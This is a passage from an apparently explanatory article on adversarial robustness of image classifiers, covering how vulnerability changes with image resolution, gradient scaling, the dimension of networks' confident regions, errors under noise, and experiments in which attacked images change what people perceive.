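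The comparison shows that N alone doesn't determine robustness, but the explanation in terms of U is less secure. The enlarged digits lie in a 784-dimensional subspace because their extra pixels are exact copies, so U is infinite for them. For photographs, U is so large that the guarantee is vacuous too. Photographs of animals and vehicles are also harder to classify than digits, even without an attack.

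### How gradients grow with image size

If enlarged images are no harder to defend in principle, something about the networks must make them easier to attack. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, traced it to gradients. A network's loss is a number that measures how wrong its answer is, and the gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each input value rises. For a small change, the most an attacker with a p-norm budget ε can add to the loss is approximately

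increase in loss ≈ ε × (q-norm of the gradient), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

For an ∞-norm attack, q is 1. The attacker moves every value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss, so the sizes of all N entries add up.

Consider a single artificial neuron that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Programmers usually start training from random weights of typical size 1/√N, which keeps the output at a sensible scale whatever the number of inputs. An attacker who changes every value by ε, matching the sign of its weight, moves the output by about

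N × ε × 1/√N = ε√N

Random noise of the same strength moves the output by only about ε, because most of the contributions cancel. Enlarging a colour image from 32 × 32 to 256 × 256 raises √N from 55 to 443, so an equally faint adversarial change moves the output eight times as far.

Earlier work had predicted growth in proportion to N because it ignored the fact that the weights shrink. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the √N rule for a broad class of untrained networks with many layers, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. The rule holds for every p-norm with p ≥ 1 if the budget ε is proportional to N^(1/p), which keeps the change per value the same. The 2-norm of the gradient doesn't depend on N, so an untrained network is about as sensitive to a 2-norm change of 1 in a large image as in a small one, although typical distances are greater in the large image.

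### What training does to the gradients

The theorem covers only networks with random weights, so the team also tested trained ones. They enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained a separate network for each size, all with the same number of adjustable weights. They spaced out the inputs to each filter so that the filter covered the same part of the picture at every size.

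After ordinary training, the 1-norm of the gradient still grew in proportion to √N, and vulnerability grew with it. Accuracy on unaltered photographs was the same at every size. Training on attacked images reduced the growth, and strong enough attacks eliminated it. Accuracy began to fall at about the strength where the growth disappeared. The trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability was then the same at all sizes, as if the networks had first shrunk the pictures to their original 32 × 32.

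On the photographs used for training, the gradients eventually stopped depending on image size, even when training included no attacks. On new photographs they grew as √N, so the networks seem to revert to the properties of random weights wherever training has not corrected them. These tests used an ∞-norm budget of 0.08% of the brightness range, a fifth of one step on the 8-bit scale. The gradient approximation should be accurate at that strength, but larger attacks might behave differently.

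The theory also suggests reducing resolution only by averaging as a remedy. Averaging m values gives each a weight of 1/m, much smaller than the usual starting size of about 1/√m, so the network should start with gradients that don't grow with image size. In tests on CIFAR-10, networks with averaging layers were more robust than networks that skipped positions or kept the largest value in each block. The improvement was smaller than predicted, because training raised the averaging networks' gradients to about ten times their starting size.

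Enlarging photographs adds no new detail, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested shrinking them. They used about 80,000 ImageNet photographs at 256 × 256, with similar categories merged into 12 classes. Vulnerability depended on size in much the same way as it had for enlarged photographs. But networks trained on attacked images balanced accuracy and robustness better at full resolution than on shrunken images. The extra detail evidently helped, so shrinking images would be a poor defence.

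### Grey borders and other tests

*Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports tests on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 images resized by interpolation, which blends neighbouring pixels. Robustness generally fell as images grew. But it was also lower for very small images under every attack tested except Carlini and Wagner's, perhaps because shrinking removes details that distinguish the classes.

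Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, isolated the effect of extra dimensions by adding a grey border to images. Adding three grey pixels on each side of an MNIST digit raises N from 784 to 1,156 but leaves every distance between digits unchanged. A classifier could ignore the border, but as the border widened, the 2-norm change needed to fool the network fell and then levelled off. The network therefore became more vulnerable both in absolute distance and relative to typical distances between digits.

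Their explanation concerns directions in which the training images don't vary. A border pixel is 0.5 in every training image, so its weight only adds a constant to the network's output. Ordinary training does little to shrink that weight, so an attacker can exploit it by altering the border. For a simplified model of clustered data and a two-layer network, the team proved that the change needed to fool the network along such directions has an upper bound that falls as the number of directions grows. The bound tends to zero in the ∞-norm, but levels off in the 2-norm if the random shifts that distinguish the clusters shrink suitably as N grows.

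Haldar and colleagues then used ImageNet photographs of dogs and churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side. One estimate of intrinsic dimension rose only from 20.9 to 22.8, while N rose from 12,288 to 307,200. Networks trained on the larger images were more vulnerable to ∞-norm attacks. This is less surprising than the border result, because a fixed ∞-norm budget allows a 2-norm change five times as large at 320 pixels as at 64. The trend would therefore appear even if the networks' tolerance in the 2-norm stayed the same.

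### Shrinking high-resolution pictures

The largest of these experiments is by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues (2026), who also estimated how little of image space real classes fill. They shrank high-resolution pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side instead of enlarging small ones, so the larger versions contained real extra detail. They used the same three collections as for those estimates: VegSeed (4,500 pictures, originally 3,456 × 4,608 pixels), Food-30 (15,000, originally 512 × 512) and ResynthDB (17,411, originally 1,024 × 1,024). On ResynthDB, a network has to identify which AI image generator made each picture.

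The team tested four architectures. Three of them, MobileNetV3-Small, EfficientNetV2-Small and ResNet-50, were convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. These were already trained on ImageNet, and the team trained them further on each collection. The fourth combined the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained on captioned images from the web, with a small classifier. The team trained only the classifier.

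Each of the four architectures had four versions: one with no defense, one trained on attacked images, one whose inputs were all compressed as JPEGs, and one whose inputs were all denoised by an AI program. Across four resolutions and three collections, this made 192 trained networks.

The attack program changed each image in many small steps that raised the network's loss, and stopped as soon as the predicted label changed. The team adjusted the step size to keep the total change small. For each network, the team reported the MSE needed to change the label on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. On Food-30 and ResynthDB, this MSE was lower at 400 pixels than at 64 for every architecture and version.

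As resolution increased, the MSE needed to fool the most robust network at each resolution fell about 6-fold on Food-30, 15-fold on VegSeed and more than 20-fold on ResynthDB. The VegSeed figure depends heavily on one unusually robust EfficientNet at 64 pixels. Fooling its counterpart at 128 pixels took only a tenth of the MSE. For ResNet-50 trained on attacked images, the needed MSE fell 5.6-fold on both VegSeed and Food-30.

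The larger networks were usually more accurate than the smaller ones on unaltered pictures, so they could still classify more pictures correctly under very weak attacks.

### From squared error to distance

The published MSE converts to a distance by the formula

2-norm distance = √(N × MSE)

The table gives results for three networks trained on attacked images, with each distance calculated from the published MSE as √(N × MSE). For ResNet-50 trained on attacked Food-30 images, the needed MSE falls from 0.000316 at 64 pixels, where N is 12,288, to 0.0000568 at 400 pixels, where N is 480,000. The distance rises from about 2.0 to about 5.2.

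| Collection and network | Measure | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-30, ResNet-50 | MSE, in millionths | 316 | 149 | 86.5 | 56.8 |
| | 2-norm distance | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| VegSeed, ResNet-50 | MSE, in millionths | 242 | 100 | 73.6 | 43.2 |
| | 2-norm distance | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| ResynthDB, MobileNet | MSE, in millionths | 71.1 | 37.5 | 5.0 | 0.21 |
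| | 2-norm distance | 0.93 | 1.36 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| Random arrays | Typical 2-norm distance | 45 | 91 | 181 | 283 |

On Food-30, an attacker has to move a high-resolution image 2.6 times as far as a low-resolution one to fool ResNet-50. The distance between random arrays grows 6.25-fold over the same range of resolutions, so the needed change falls from 4.4% of that distance to 1.8%. At high resolution, the network is therefore harder to fool in absolute distance but easier to fool relative to the distance between random arrays.

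For MobileNet on ResynthDB, the choice makes no difference. The needed distance rises at first but ends at about a third of its starting value, while the MSE falls 340-fold. The needed distance also falls for undefended networks, from 0.30 to 0.20 for MobileNet and from 0.29 to 0.16 for ResNet-50. Across the collections and versions, there are 36 comparisons of 64 pixels with 400 pixels for the three convolutional architectures. The needed distance rose in 28, fell in seven and stayed level in one. All seven falls were on ResynthDB, with MobileNet or ResNet-50.

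The task probably explains part of this. A picture of a dish still looks like the same dish after a small change, but the traces that distinguish one image generator from another can be faint. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that resolution matters more for classifiers that rely on such weak cues. At 400 pixels, the network can use fine traces that shrinking the image would remove, and a slight change may be enough to disguise them.

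Some of these attacks may also be too small to survive being saved in an ordinary 8-bit image file. An MSE of 0.21 millionths corresponds to a typical change of about an eighth of a brightness step per value. Rounding to 8 bits removes any change smaller than half a step, so the attack would survive only if its changes were concentrated in relatively few values. At 400 pixels, the typical change was below half a step for every ResynthDB network.

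### Comparison with the cube theorems

When a class fills the cube evenly, the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees that 99% of its images are either misclassified or can be made so by a 2-norm change of at most 0.95, whatever the resolution. The gradient theory also predicts that the distance needed to fool untrained networks doesn't depend on resolution. If the same were true of trained networks, the distance would be equal for images 64 and 400 pixels wide, and the MSE would be 39 times smaller at 400.

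On Food-30 and VegSeed, all 24 comparisons for convolutional networks show a smaller fall in MSE than that. Some of the absolute distances also exceed the theorem's threshold for classes that fill the cube evenly. If the Food-30 classes did so, a change of 0.95 would be enough for 99% of images at either size, but the attacks on ResNet-50 needed 2.0 and 5.2 to fool it on 90%. This agrees with the evidence that real classes fill only a tiny part of the cube, so the theorem's threshold for them is far above any of the measured changes.

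Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the cube theorem to attackers who want a particular wrong label. If the classifier gives that label to a share V of the cube, the extra distance needed is at most

√(ln(1/V)/π)

For 30 equal classes, this extra distance is 1.04 at any resolution, so it becomes negligible compared with the total distance needed, which grows with the image. On Food-30, choosing the label multiplied the needed MSE by 3.6 at 64 pixels and by 2.6 at 400, on average over the target labels. This relative increase fell with resolution, as the theorem suggests, but the extra distance rose from about 1.7 to 3.2. On ResynthDB, the relative increase was slightly higher at 400 pixels than at 64. The theorem assumes a moderate density ceiling, which these classes don't have, so the match on Food-30 may have another cause.

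### Separating resolution from training

An attack can find a change that fools a network, but a smaller change might also fool it, so every measured distance is an upper limit on the smallest one. The attack may also work better at some resolutions than at others, which would distort the trend. JPEG compression is a particular concern, because its rounding makes gradients hard to follow, and the most robust ResynthDB network at 400 pixels used it. If the attack missed smaller changes on that network, the true fall in MSE is larger than the measured one.

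Training is harder to separate from resolution, because each resolution had its own networks. The attacks used in training took up to 200 steps of size 0.01. If each step moved the image by 0.01 in the 2-norm, which is the usual convention, no training image moved by more than 2.0 at any resolution. That limit is an MSE of 326 millionths at 64 pixels but only 8.3 millionths at 400. The networks for large images would therefore have been trained against much weaker attacks, relative to typical distances. This could account for part of the fall in the table but not all of it, since the needed MSE for undefended ResNet-50 on Food-30 also fell about 8-fold.

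The CLIP networks provide a partial control because they resize every picture to 224 × 224 and pass it to the same encoder. The MSE needed to fool the undefended version on Food-30 still fell 6.5-fold, and the number of values entering the encoder cannot have caused this. If the attacker changes the picture before the resizing, a larger original offers more values to adjust and allows finer patterns. If the attack comes after the resizing, N is the same throughout, and the needed distance falls along with the MSE. The comparisons above leave out the CLIP networks for this reason.

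A cleaner test uses one trained network at several resolutions. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) reports such a test for networks trained on attacked photographs with an ∞-norm budget of 4/255. Testing them on larger versions of the same pictures, within a range of 192 to 384 pixels a side, raised both ordinary and robust accuracy. The best network reached 57.3% robust accuracy at 256 pixels. With a 2-norm budget that grew in proportion to the side, the gains were marginal. The networks still withstood changes that grew as fast as typical distances between images, much like the networks that Shafahi and colleagues trained on attacked digits.

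## What trained networks and people do

An ordinary CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench labels 94.8% of the test photographs correctly, but none under attack at the usual ∞-norm budget of 8/255. The best network on the leaderboard labels 73.7% correctly under attack. Both were tested on the same photographs at the same budget, so the geometry of the photographs cannot explain the difference. People's judgements define the right answers, so researchers have also tried to fool people to learn how sensitive a good classifier should be.

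### The best networks in 2026

Progress on CIFAR-10 was fast at first and then slowed. Madry's network reached 44.0% in 2018 under the leaderboard's attacks. The best figure rose to 65.9% in 2020, 71.1% in 2023 and 73.7% in 2024, and was unchanged in April 2026.

For ImageNet, the usual budget is half as large, at 4/255. In July 2026, Bunzel found an average robust accuracy of 46.7% among the leaderboard's 30 ImageNet networks, with the best at roughly 64%. Robust networks also make more mistakes on unaltered photographs. The ten most robust ImageNet networks label 77.9% of them correctly on average, compared with 91.0% for the best ordinary network. Part of that gap comes from differences in design. The 30 robust networks are on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

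### The inputs a network is sure about

Salvatore and colleagues look for the cause of vulnerability in a network's perceptual manifold, their term for the set of inputs that the network confidently assigns to a class. For "cat", this set contains every array in image space to which the network gives a probability above 0.9 of being a cat.

Nobody can list all the arrays in such a region, so the team samples it by climbing from noise:

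1. Draw a random array.
2. Change its values slightly in the direction that most increases the logarithm of the network's probability for "cat".
3. Reset any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probability exceeds 0.9, and keep the result.

The team collected up to a million images per class this way and measured their dimension with two methods. One is the participation ratio, the effective number of dimensions calculated from the covariances. The other uses the distances from each image to its two nearest neighbours. If images evenly fill d dimensions, the second neighbour is more than μ times as far away as the first with probability μ^(−d), so the observed distance ratios give an estimate of d. This method underestimates high dimensions, so its results for networks are lower limits.

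| Network | Values per image | Participation ratio, confident region | Participation ratio, photographs | Two-neighbour estimate, confident region | Two-neighbour estimate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| CLIP, cats at 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
| CLIP, scenes such as bedrooms | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |
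| Ordinary ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | not measured | not measured |

CLIP scores how well an image matches a caption, so the team defined CLIP's confident region for a caption as all arrays that score at least 0.6. Photographs typically score about 0.3 with a simple caption such as "an image of a cat", so this region leaves out most photographs of cats. The region for a caption of random letters had about the same dimension as the region for a caption describing a bedroom.

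Because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues argue that a network confidently assigns exponentially more images to "cat" than people would. They reason that if the region for "cat" fills most of image space, every photograph of a truck must be close to it.

### From dimension to distance

To make this argument precise, the team replaces the confident region with a filled ellipsoid that has d dimensions and is centred on a random array. The average squared distance from another random array to the ellipsoid has two parts:

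- **Outside the ellipsoid's dimensions:** the difference between two random arrays has an average square of 1/6 in every direction. The ellipsoid has no width in N − d directions, which contribute (N − d)/6.
- **Within its dimensions:** the array is typically √(d/6) from the centre. If R is the root-mean-square radius of the ellipsoid, about √(d/6) − R of that distance lies outside it, or nothing if R is larger.

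Adding the two parts gives

average squared distance ≈ (N − d)/6 + (√(d/6) − R)², where the second term is 0 if R exceeds √(d/6)

The team drew the radii evenly between 6 and 30, which makes R about 19.3. For N = 3,072 and d = 10, the squared distance is 510, almost the same as the 512 between two random arrays. For d = 3,072, the formula gives 11 and the team's simulation gives about 50. The formula underestimates the squared distance here because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere and ignores its narrow directions. The simulation puts the distance from a random array to the full-dimensional ellipsoid at about 7, compared with 22.6 between two random arrays.

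A high-dimensional ellipsoid is close to a random array only if it is also wide. If R is close to 0, the formula gives about N/6 for every d, so even a tiny ball with all N dimensions is about as far from a random array as a single point is. The radii in the example are so large that the full-dimensional ellipsoid has more volume than image space. The formula therefore illustrates the argument but does not predict how close a real network's region is.

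### Eighteen networks compared

Salvatore and colleagues then tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks and found, as they had predicted, that more robust networks have confident regions that are lower in dimension and farther from random arrays. The participation ratio fell from about 3,060 for the ordinary network to about 250 for the most robust ones. The squared distance from a random array to the region rose from near zero to about 600, a distance of about 24.5. These distances are upper limits, because a climb may miss a nearer point in the region.

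Distances from noise matter for robustness only if distances from photographs behave similarly. The team checked this for the class "truck" by starting the climb from photographs of other things. The photographs were consistently slightly closer to the region than the random arrays, and networks with larger distances from noise tended to have larger distances from photographs too.

Even in the most robust networks, the confident regions had far more dimensions than photographs have, and most images sampled from them looked like static. The exceptions came from the classes with the fewest dimensions. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, people could recognise the animals in the samples for "horse", "dog" and "deer", whose participation ratios (the measure of dimension) were 140, 133 and 80. Although a network with 43% robust accuracy had gained a good deal of robustness, its ratios still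 ran from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and the samples for every class looked like noise.

The ImageNet networks showed the same trends. The team left out networks with masked gradients. The climb failed for one class in two of the 18 CIFAR-10 networks, including the top-ranked one.

### What the climb from noise measures

The measured dimension depends heavily on where the climb starts. Before any climb, a million random arrays of 3,072 values would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, slightly below 3,072 because the sample is finite. The ordinary network's figure is almost the same, about 3,060, because its confident regions are so close to the random arrays that the climb barely alters them. Images of a single uniform colour vary in only three directions, so if the climb from them were equally short, the same method would give a participation ratio near 3.

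In a strict sense, every confident region has all N dimensions. A network's confidence changes continuously, so if it is above 0.9 for one array, it is above 0.9 for all arrays close enough to it. The set of arrays that a person would call a cat also has all N dimensions, because a person can still see the cat through faint static. Salvatore and colleagues compare the network's region with a collection of photographs, which is only a small part of what people would accept.

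Other factors could also explain the correlation with robustness. Networks trained on attacked images tend to be less confident, with typical probabilities of 60–70% on photographs they label correctly, while ordinary networks often exceed 95%. A threshold of 0.9 is therefore harder for robust networks to reach, whatever the shape of their classes. A longer climb also leaves more of the network's own patterns in the image, which can lower the participation ratio. Dimension and distance come from the same climb, so they are not independent evidence. Testing for a causal effect would require training networks to have smaller confident regions and checking whether they became more robust, but none of the 18 networks was trained for that purpose.

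The distances are more informative than the dimensions. A small change to a random array, or to a photograph of something else, can make an ordinary network confident that the image shows a truck. Changes to the same photographs must be much larger to fool more robust networks.

### Errors in random noise

A network's mistakes on noisy photographs also help to predict how easily an attacker can fool it. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, which gave the limit for noisy copies described earlier, also considers the clean photograph. Suppose the border between right and wrong answers is flat near the photograph. If noise with standard deviation σ causes errors at some rate, then

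distance to the nearest error = σ × t

where t is the number that a bell-curve value exceeds with probability equal to the error rate. For a 1% error rate, t is 2.33. The number of dimensions doesn't appear in the formula, but the noise itself moves the image by about σ√N. As N grows, the nearest error therefore gets closer relative to the noise.

The team tested this on three CIFAR-10 networks and two ImageNet networks. For each test photograph, it found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate, then used an attack to search for the nearest error. Most of the distances to these errors were close to those predicted for a flat border. The network trained on attacked images deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted.

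In one example, an ImageNet network labeled a photograph of a panda "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time when noise moved the image by a distance of about 31. If the border of the "miniature poodle" region were flat, the nearest such error would be 0.25 away, and an attack found one at 0.19. An attack that could choose any wrong label found an error at 0.024, so looking at errors for a single label can make a photograph seem much safer than it is.

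For noisy copies of photographs, all five networks' distances to the nearest error were already close to the theoretical maximum for their error rates, so they could become much more robust on those copies only by making fewer mistakes. With noise of σ = 0.1, for example, half of the copies can be more than 0.5 from any error only if the error rate is below about 1 in 3 million.

Training on noisy images made networks moderately more robust to attacks, and training on attacked images reduced errors on noisy images. Several defences that attackers had already broken did not reduce these errors either. The link is not universal, since Madry's MNIST network became robust to small attacks without improving on noisy images.

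These results trace nearby errors to the network's wider failure to handle noise, but they don't explain that failure. Learning from limited data seems to be part of the cause. A CIFAR-10 network trained on noisy images was 99.9% accurate on its training photographs with noise of σ = 0.15, but only 77.5% accurate on new photographs with the same noise.

### Networks with random weights

A proof from 2025 finds adversarial examples without assuming anything about how images are distributed. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* takes one fixed input and a network whose first layer has random weights. The input has several positions, each with d channels, and the sign of the network's output gives its answer. In the simplest version, every unit in the network responds to a reversed input with a reversed output. The proof then has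 three steps:

1. Rotate the d channel values in the same way at every position. This has the same effect as rotating the random weights. Since all rotated versions of the weights are equally likely, the original input is no more special than any rotated version of it.
2. Reversing an input reverses the answer. Among all the rotated inputs, the two answers are therefore equally common, unless the output is exactly 0.
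3. By an isoperimetric inequality for rotations, nearly every rotation is close to one that gives the opposite answer. The original input is therefore probably close to such an input too.

With probability at least 1 − 2e^(−τ²/32), some change no larger than τ/√(d − 2) times the input's 2-norm flips the answer. For a probability of 99%, τ is about 13.

The limit depends on the number of channels, not on N. A colour photograph has only three channels, so the theorem gives no useful limit for a network that scans it with small filters. If every unit in the first layer instead receives the whole image, all N values count as channels of a single position. The required change is then at most 3.4% of the image's 2-norm for a 224 × 224 colour image, and 23% for a 32 × 32 one. A second theorem covers the type of unit most common in image networks, but it has unspecified constants and requires the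 number of channels to grow.

The proof allows any input, so the vulnerability comes entirely from the network. The theorem doesn't cover trained weights, and training could remove the vulnerability. But Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that trained networks keep some properties of random weights on photographs outside the training set, so the result is relevant to real networks.

### Changing what people see

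Dai and Gifford argued that their bounds also cover people who label images. Their theorem allows photographs to be exceptions, so only an experiment can show how people respond to altered photographs. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, ran such an experiment with 119 participants recruited online. Each participant saw a 224 × 224 colour image for a fifth of a second and then chose one of nine animal categories.

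An attack program needs gradients, which nobody can compute for a person. The team therefore attacked networks and showed the resulting images to people. It used an ordinary network and three others trained on attacked images with 2-norm budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The changes to the photographs ranged from 0.1 to 50 in the 2-norm.

Attacks on the ordinary network barely affected people's answers. When the team instead attacked the network trained at a budget of 3, a change of 30 made about 90% of people's answers differ from the original category. In another test, the team chose a new category in advance, and participants picked it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a photograph of the new category, with the same limit of 30, had almost no effect.

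The median distance between photographs in the collection was about 132, between the earlier rough estimates of 124 and 155 for ImageNet. A change of 30 is 23% of that median and 19% of the distance between random arrays. Spread evenly, it alters each value by about 20 steps out of 255. It is about two and a half times the largest 2-norm change that an ∞-norm limit of 8/255 allows for images of this size.

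Random noise of the same size hardly affected people's accuracy. The supplement to the published paper, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, gives an error rate of 13.4% with the noise and 11.6% without it, a difference within the margin of error. This also supports the objection to Salvatore and colleagues' comparison, because the noise extends in all 150,528 directions and people still recognise the animals. Yet adding such noise to a class of photographs with a participation ratio of 20 would raise the ratio only to about 24.

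The short display does not explain the results, because the effect was about as strong in a follow-up with a budget of 20 when participants saw the images for 0.8 seconds. The attacks also worked on photographs from outside the original collection, with success rates of 51% and 55% for a category chosen in advance.

Much smaller changes also had some effect. With the best of the attacked networks, a change of about 9, or 7% of the typical distance, made participants choose the intended category 10% of the time. A change generally had to be about twice as large to mislead people as often as it misled a second network trained in the same way as the attacked one. Gaziv and colleagues point out that their networks are imperfect models of human vision, so there may be smaller changes that work on people.

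### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

The budget of 8/255 at 32 × 32 is smaller relative to typical distances, but it too can change what people see. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their leading network got wrong under attack. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled the attacked images and recorded how confident they were. The three people then labelled the originals.

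The people correctly labelled an average of about 64% of the attacked images they were shown, about 25% lower than their accuracy on the originals. The team estimated that human performance levels off near 90% by assuming that people would label the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, which gives an average accuracy of 90.5% on the whole test set.

The people also misread some of the blurry originals, and their accuracy on those suggests that the attacks account for about 6 of the missing 9.5 points. However, the attacks targeted a network, and attacks designed to fool people might lower their accuracy further. The team notes that the 90.5% does not measure people's robustness to such attacks. Three labellers from the research team are also a small and unusual sample.

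The team counted an image as a valid test if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. For 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong label, so the attack had apparently made the image look like another class. Most of the rest were too ambiguous to recognise. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimate for people from 90.5% to 96.5%.

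The images that resemble another class also suggest that the measured class separations may be too large. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest images from different classes are 0.212 apart in the ∞-norm, but the attacks made some photographs look like another class with changes of at most 0.031 (8/255). If those altered images count as members of the new class, the true separation is at most 0.031, and no classifier can both be perfectly robust to changes of that size and always agree with people.

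The team reached a similar limit through a separate calculation. It used hundreds of training runs to estimate the gain in robust accuracy from larger networks and from more and better data. The fitted curve levels off near 90%. Matching the estimate for people would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the team used to train its best network. The agreement between the two figures is suggestive, but a forecast so far beyond the training runs is uncertain, and a better training method could change the curve.

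### How much sensitivity a good classifier needs

The table compares these results, using the estimated typical distance of 19.2 for CIFAR-10 and the measured median of 132 for the animal photographs. The human figure for CIFAR-10 assumes that people would correctly label every attacked image that the network got right.

| Who labels the images | Change | Largest 2-norm change | Share of typical distance between photographs | Labels that differ from the original |
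|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, CIFAR-10 | Attack on that network | 1.74 | 9% | 100% |
| Best robust network, CIFAR-10 | Attack on that network | 1.74 | 9% | 26% |
| People, CIFAR-10 | Attack on the best robust network | 1.74 | 9% | about 10% |
| People, animals at 224 × 224 | Random noise | 30 | 23% | 13% |
| People, animals at 224 × 224 | Attack on a robust network | 30 | 23% | about 90% |

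A good classifier should be somewhat sensitive to changes in an image, as Dai and Gifford argued from their parachute drawing. If a change of 30 to a photograph of a dog makes people see a fish, a classifier that still labels the picture "dog" does not match their judgment.

Changes of this kind account for only a minority of the best CIFAR-10 network's failures. The network fails on the 727 invalid images, about 7% of the test set, and on another 1,902 images, or 19%, that the team judged valid. The ordinary network fails on all of them, so people don't share most of its sensitivity.

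The gap is wider still at higher resolution. The attack on the panda photograph succeeded with a change of 0.19, while the smallest change that led people to pick the attacker's chosen category 10% of the time was about 9, nearly 50 times larger. With better models of human vision, researchers may find smaller changes that work on people, and more sensitivity would then count as proper.
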